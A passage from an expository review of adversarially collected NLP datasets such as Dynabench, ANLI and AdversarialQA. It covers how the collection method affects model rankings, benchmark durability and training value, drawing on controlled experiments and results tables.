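Models that tended to choose the same options as Haiku also lost more from the filtering. The correlation across twelve models was 0.89, but it falls to 0.58 without one model that almost always answered "A". Eleven of the twelve did far better than chance on the items Ovcharov had removed, so other models could also use most of Haiku's clues. Filtering against a target evidently finds some faults that many models share and some that are closer to the target's own. The experiment used a single target and covered only guessing from the options, which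 is narrower than answering questions. It tests Dynabench's hope for future models more than it tests Dynabench's remedy.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a test that keeps only questions above a threshold on a selection score. Raising the threshold from 1.25 to 3 hardly changed the ranking of models. This experiment changed only how strict the selection was, whereas Phang and colleagues changed the model used to select questions, so it offers little reassurance about a test built around one model's failures.

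### Comparing models when the test keeps changing

Because each round has a new target model, a score on round 3 is not comparable with a score on round 2. Kiela and colleagues considered this the main obstacle to adoption. They replied that researchers already cope with the same problem in the annual machine translation contests, which use new texts each time. Researchers don't compare a score from 2014 directly with one from 2016.

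*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes Dynabench's later and better reply, a service built into the platform. Researchers submit the model itself instead of its answers. When a new round appears, the service can run every stored model on it, so old and new models have scores on the same questions. Researchers also cannot choose which results to report, because the service runs each model on all the tests.

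Rerunning models supplies the missing scores but doesn't remove the bias towards or against particular models, because a model rerun on a round written against related models is still penalized.

Dynaboard reduces the target model's effect on rankings by combining several tests. By default, its NLI ranking gave equal weight to SNLI, the two MultiNLI sets and the three ANLI rounds. In the table above, BERT averages 53.7% over these six tests and RoBERTa averages 61.5%. But much of that gap comes from ANLI round 1, where BERT scores zero because the examples were chosen to fool it. Without that round, the averages are 64.4% and 64.3%, even though RoBERTa scores higher on SNLI and both MultiNLI sets. The choice of target models, and the number of rounds each was used in, can affect the ranking as much as the quality of the models does.

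Ma and colleagues ran five well-known models on each of Dynaboard's four tasks, plus a sixth on question answering, and the first rankings roughly matched the order from SuperGLUE. DeBERTa came first on all four tasks. These results are some evidence that mixing adversarial and ordinary tests produces sensible rankings, but they provide little evidence about the adversarial sets on their own.

Accuracy or F1 made up only half of the default ranking. The rest came from speed, memory use, and whether a model's answers stayed the same after small changes to the text, such as a typing error or a different name. Users could adjust these weights and the weight of each dataset, so someone who distrusted the adversarial rounds could give them no weight. The ranking did not include the live error rate, which avoids some of the objections to frozen tests. Ma and colleagues hoped to add it later.

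### Whether costlier examples last longer

Kiela and colleagues argued that the extra cost of adversarial examples could still be "a bargain" if the resulting tests lasted longer. An ANLI example cost about $1.00, so on price alone it would have to stay useful for twice as long as an SNLI example, or about 1.6 times as long as a MultiNLI example, which cost $0.64. They also expected costs to rise as models improved. ANLI's writing times support this, averaging 199 seconds per confirmed error in the first round, 355 in the second and 284 in the third.

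ANLI was hard at first. In 2020, Nie and colleagues' best model scored 55.1% on the combined test after training on all three rounds, while the much larger GPT-3, given a few examples, scored barely above chance. By late 2021, the largest DeBERTa models beat chance on the two hardest rounds without training on ANLI. These results are too old to show whether ANLI can still distinguish between the best models.

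A broader study gives the defence only weak support. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and counted a benchmark as saturated when its top five models scored too close together to tell apart reliably. By their index, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Larger and newer tests were less saturated, as were tests curated by experts when compared with others of a similar age. They suggest that adversarial design may also help, and name Dynabench as an example. But none of their six hypotheses concerned adversarial collection, and the age of the benchmarks complicates the comparison.

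Lasting longer would also not make a test fair. No model scored above 45% on the MultiNLI questions that survived the strongest filter, so these questions leave plenty of room for improvement, but they rank models badly. Akhtar and colleagues similarly distinguish saturation from "stagnation", in which the leading models are indistinguishable even though their scores are low.

Humanity's Last Exam is a more recent example of a test screened against models, though it differs from Dynabench both in how it was screened and in having experts write its questions. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The use of tools means the two scores are not fully comparable, but the increase is large for a period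 of under two years. The low initial scores were partly a result of the screening, much like BERT's zero on ANLI's first round.

Some of the remaining errors come from the exam's own reference answers. A July 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, cited in *HLE-Verified*, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers, so someone who answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%. Showing that the screening caused these errors would also require the error rate among the questions it removed. Whatever causes them, such errors lower scores and can make a test look more durable than it is.

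## Controlled experiments on training with adversarial data

Adversarially collected examples could be good training data even if they make an unfair test. Bowman rejected adversarial collection for building tests but thought it promising for training. Kiela and colleagues were more guarded, expecting the benefit to depend on the task and the model. They cited AdversarialQA's finding that models trained only on adversarial questions did worse on ordinary ones, while models trained on a mixture did not.

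### AdversarialQA as training data

Bartolo and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 questions, either from SQuAD or from one of their three adversarial collections. They chose SQuAD questions about the same passages as the adversarial ones. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores on SQuAD, Natural Questions and DROP. Natural Questions consists of real search queries. DROP's questions often require arithmetic or comparison, and their writers also had to fool a BiDAF model.

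| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 |
| Written to fool BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 |
| Written to fool BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 |
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 |

RoBERTa scored lower on SQuAD as the models targeted by its training questions got stronger, but training on SQuAD itself gives a model an advantage on that test. On Natural Questions, adversarial training changed RoBERTa's score by between −1.2 and +4.1 points. BERT did worse there, dropping from 68.2 to 62.4 when trained on the questions targeting RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues described these results as strong generalisation that weakened as the target models improved, a more favourable interpretation than the Dynabench paper's.

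Adding 10,000 adversarial questions to SQuAD's full training set of about 88,000 eliminated the drop in SQuAD scores. RoBERTa then scored between 86.5 and 86.7 on SQuAD, compared with 86.3 without the extra questions. When the added questions were the ones targeting RoBERTa, its F1 on that collection's test set rose from 26.7 to 45.9. Adversarial questions made up only a tenth of the mixture, though, and Kiela and colleagues warned that the result might not hold if one kind of data heavily outnumbered the other.

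These comparisons can't show that trying to fool a model caused the differences, because different people wrote SQuAD's questions at a different time. Label quality may also have differed, since the human checks covered only the validation and test questions.

### Assigning writers at random

Kaushik and colleagues addressed the first problem with a randomized experiment. They randomly assigned people to three groups that wrote questions on 10,000 short Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (another pretrained language model), and the third wrote questions with no model present. The experiment involved 984 people, 741 of them as writers. Every writer earned $0.75 for five questions about a passage, and those facing a model earned another $0.15 each time it answered incorrectly, which could double their pay. Each group produced about 50,000 questions.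 The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

The researchers then built matched training sets. Suppose two of the five questions written to fool BERT about some passage had succeeded:

- The "fooled" set took those two questions.
- The "random" set took any two of the same five, whether or not they had fooled BERT.
- The standard set took two of the five questions that someone had written about the passage with no model present.

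All three sets therefore had the same number of questions about each passage, and about 11,300 in total. The ELECTRA versions had about 14,600. The difference between the random and standard sets measures the effect of trying to fool a model, and that between the fooled and random sets measures the effect of keeping only the questions that succeeded.

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set, ten times each. They measured exact match (EM), the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. Training on adversarial data usually improved scores on other adversarial tests. On AdversarialQA's RoBERTa-targeted questions, RoBERTa scored 21.9 EM after training on the BERT fooled set and 12.8 after training on the standard set. In one exception, BERT scored 25.1 on the BiDAF-targeted questions after training on the fooled set and 30.1 after training on the standard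 one.

The results were very different on 12 out-of-domain datasets, whose questions came from sources such as biomedical papers, news and trivia. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 when trained on standard data rather than adversarial data, and by more than 10 EM points on six. On the biomedical questions, it scored 35.1 when trained on the standard set and 23.5 when trained on the fooled set.

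Those large gaps all involve the fooled set. Averaging the published scores over the 12 datasets gives a fuller picture. This table shows how many EM points the BERT-targeted sets trailed the standard set, both alone and after the researchers added 23,100 of the original Natural Questions examples to every set:

| Model trained | Fooled | Random | Fooled + original data | Random + original data |
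|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.8 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| RoBERTa | 5.9 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 0.7 |

(The table leaves out ELECTRA because, in the published results, ten of its 12 EM scores for the fooled set plus original data are identical to BERT's, which looks like a copying error.)

Adding ordinary data narrowed the gap, as the AdversarialQA results would suggest, but standard questions were still the better addition on average. The random sets also usually beat the fooled sets on both adversarial and ordinary tests. Kaushik and colleagues inferred that trying to fool a model explained their results better than succeeding did. This explanation fits the gains on adversarial tests, where the random sets did about as well as the fooled sets or better, but not the losses on ordinary tests. There, keeping only the questions that fooled the model accounts for more than two-thirds of the average deficit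 for both models in the table.

It seems wise for training data to include failed attempts to fool the model, as ANLI's does and AdversarialQA's does not. Wrong labels may be part of the reason, since they are more common among the examples a model appears to get wrong. Kaushik and colleagues had about a fifth of the questions checked and discarded all the work of unreliable writers, but a bad question from a generally careful writer could remain in the data.

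DROP was the main exception among the 12 datasets. RoBERTa scored 38.1 on it when trained on the BERT random set, 34.1 with the fooled set and only 24.4 with the standard set. DROP is itself an adversarial test, so it is unsurprising that adversarial training helped, but the standard set also did strangely badly. With an equal number of original Natural Questions examples, RoBERTa scored 34.7.

### What the bonus encouraged people to write

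Because the researchers had assigned writers at random, they could attribute differences between the questions to the presence of a model. These are the counts for three opening words in the BERT validation sets, which had 1,130 questions each:

| First word | Fooled | Random | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |

BERT was probably good at finding names and dates, so writers who wanted the bonus learned to ask about other things. In samples of 100 questions, 11 from the fooled set and 18 from the random set required reasoning about numbers, compared with 7 from the standard set. The ELECTRA samples showed no such increase. A few writers ignored the instructions and asked about the text as an object, for instance requesting a number one digit less than the largest in the passage.

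This is the coverage problem that Bowman and Dahl described, but in training data. A model trained on few questions about dates learns little about answering them, however good the target model was. Kaushik and colleagues suggested having people edit existing questions to keep the new ones closer to ordinary language, but they didn't test this. Dynabench's sentiment project had found that editing real reviews produced more varied sentences, but variety doesn't guarantee better training. Kiela and colleagues themselves cited an earlier experiment by Huang, Liu and Bowman in which edited NLI examples had not improved generalization.

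### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace and colleagues suspected that a single round was too short to show the benefits of adversarial data collection, and that data from many rounds, with the target model retrained between them, might cover most of what the task requires.

Doing this for a whole language task could take years, so the researchers limited the task to ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books. They asked people to write sentences that each paragraph either did or did not entail. One group wrote with no model present, another tried to fool the same RoBERTa model throughout, and the last tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, 550 in each of 20 rounds. After other workers checked the labels, 7,684 sentences remained from the group with no model, 7,102 from the group with the fixed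 model and 6,911 from the group with the retrained model.

For the test, three of the authors and five other researchers wrote 1,000 new examples about the same paragraphs, with no model present. The team dropped 21 examples because too few crowdworkers agreed with their labels.

Standard data gave the best accuracy over the first four rounds, then levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on data from the updated target had reached 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data. Those two figures imply the accuracy with standard data:

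error with updated-target data = 100% − 84.4% = 15.6%

error with standard data = 15.6% / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 21.1%

That is an accuracy of about 79%. The gap of 5.5 points amounts to roughly 54 questions out of 979 and was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The fixed target's data was significantly better than standard data and significantly worse than the updated target's. People scored 93.2%, so even the best model made more than twice as many errors.

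This was a success for adversarial collection, especially since the updated-target set was the smallest of the three. It also suggests that progress need not stall after three rounds in practice, as it can in the worst case of Shirali and colleagues' theorem.

Wallace and colleagues looked for an explanation in the sentences themselves, after cutting all three sets to the same size:

| Measure | No model | Fixed target | Updated target |
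|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Distinct word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy from the second sentence alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Entailment rate when nearly all words overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The last two rows measure annotation artifacts, so lower values are better. Ideally, a sentence that reuses the paragraph's words would be no more likely to follow from it than any other sentence.

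Some of these differences are less impressive than they look. The updated-target sentences were about 20% longer than the standard ones, so they had more room for distinct words and word pairs. Always choosing the most common label, "not entailed", would score 58.5% on the standard data and 54.6% on the updated-target data. A model given only the second sentence beat those baselines by 16.9 and 15.1 points respectively, so the updated target's improvement over the standard data is much smaller than the table suggests. The fixed target did best on this measure, with the smallest margin, 13.0 points.

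The data also helped ALBERT, another pretrained model, which had not served as a target. ALBERT reached 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with data collected against the fixed target and 85.8% with data collected against the updated target. The 2.7-point gain over standard data is about half of RoBERTa's, so some of RoBERTa's gain was probably specific to the target model.

Each updated-target example cost about twice as much as a standard one, so about ten rounds with an updated target cost as much as 20 rounds without a model. Wallace and colleagues judged from their accuracy curves that adversarial data was still better for the same money, because standard data stopped improving accuracy so early.

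### How far the twenty-round result reaches

The test examples were new but used the same paragraphs as the training data. Wallace and colleagues also tested their final models on other text, using MultiNLI's new-sources test and HANS, which checks whether a model labels a sentence true just because it repeats the passage's words. All three models did about as well as the model they had started from, so twenty rounds of adversarial data had produced no measurable gain in robustness beyond the ten paragraphs.

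That doesn't show that a larger project would fail, since a few thousand sentences about ten paragraphs may be too narrow to teach a model much about other text. But it means the experiment doesn't overturn Kaushik and colleagues' main finding, which was about performance on unfamiliar sources. The two designs differ in almost every respect that matters:

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
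|---|---|---|
| Task | Extractive question answering | NLI with two labels |
| Rounds | 1 | 20 |
| Training examples per passage | About 3 | About 700 |
| Use of ordinary data | None at first, then mixed in | Used to train the starting model |
| Main test | 12 datasets from other sources | New examples about the same ten passages |
| Better training data | Standard | Adversarial, with an updated target |

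The results may be compatible. In the NLI experiment, standard data led for the first four rounds, by which time people had written about 220 sentences per paragraph. If the number of examples per passage matters most, Kaushik and colleagues' experiment stopped far too early for adversarial data to catch up. Matching that density on the 3,412 passages in their BERT training sets would take about 750,000 questions. This explanation fails if the total number of examples matters more, because their 11,300 questions already outnumber all the verified examples in the updated-target set. Neither experiment varied the number of passages and the number of rounds separately, so they can't settle which matters more.

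The NLI test may also have suited the adversarial data, because it was loosely based on categories of reasoning from Williams and colleagues' analysis of ANLI, itself an adversarial dataset. However, the test questions were written without a model, and pooled validation data from all three groups showed the same trend.

### Later experiments on hate speech and a large language model

A later Dynabench project trained a model on adversarial data and tested it on unfamiliar material, but had no comparison group. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, built a German hate speech dataset of 10,996 examples over four rounds. People wrote freely in the first round. Later they checked translated English examples and newspaper sentences that the model had flagged as hateful, and edited earlier examples to reverse their labels.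 Adding the data from all four rounds to existing web data raised the model's score by 18 to 20 points on both the project's own test and the German version of HateCheck. Its score on ordinary web data fell slightly.

The HateCheck gain is the more persuasive of the two because the test is independent of the project. As with the earlier English project, though, the gain could come from the extra data alone.

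Results from the editing round only partly support the remedy that Kaushik and colleagues had proposed. Edited examples fooled the model 37.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for examples written from scratch in the same round. But when Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 examples from the editing round alone, the model's accuracy on direct threats in HateCheck fell from 94% to 56%. With 800 examples drawn from all four rounds, it fell only to about 87%. Most examples from the editing round were not hateful, which may have led the model to flag too few threats.

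In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) studied a related question by fine-tuning a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, on 10,000 SNLI examples. They then replaced up to 500 examples per label with others from SNLI that the model had got wrong. This did not improve average accuracy, which went from 59.6% to 59.4% on difficult out-of-domain tests, including ANLI, and from 79.6% to 78.6% on easier ones.

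Bad labels are a likely cause. When the researchers inspected 50 misclassified examples, they disagreed with the label on 54%, compared with 4% for the original training data. Dynabench's checkers would have caught many of these, so the result points more to the risk of using misclassified examples without checking their labels than to a flaw in Dynabench itself.

Choosing examples on which the model was most uncertain worked better. Accuracy on the difficult tests rose to 61.1%, and the gain was statistically significant in a longer experiment with 20 training runs. The researchers disagreed with only 24% of the labels in this group. Kiela and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2021 that Dynabench could reward people for finding examples that left a model unsure, even if its answer was right.

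Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on SNLI lowered its score on the difficult tests by more than any of these choices could raise it. The model had scored 64.8% on those tests before Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned it.
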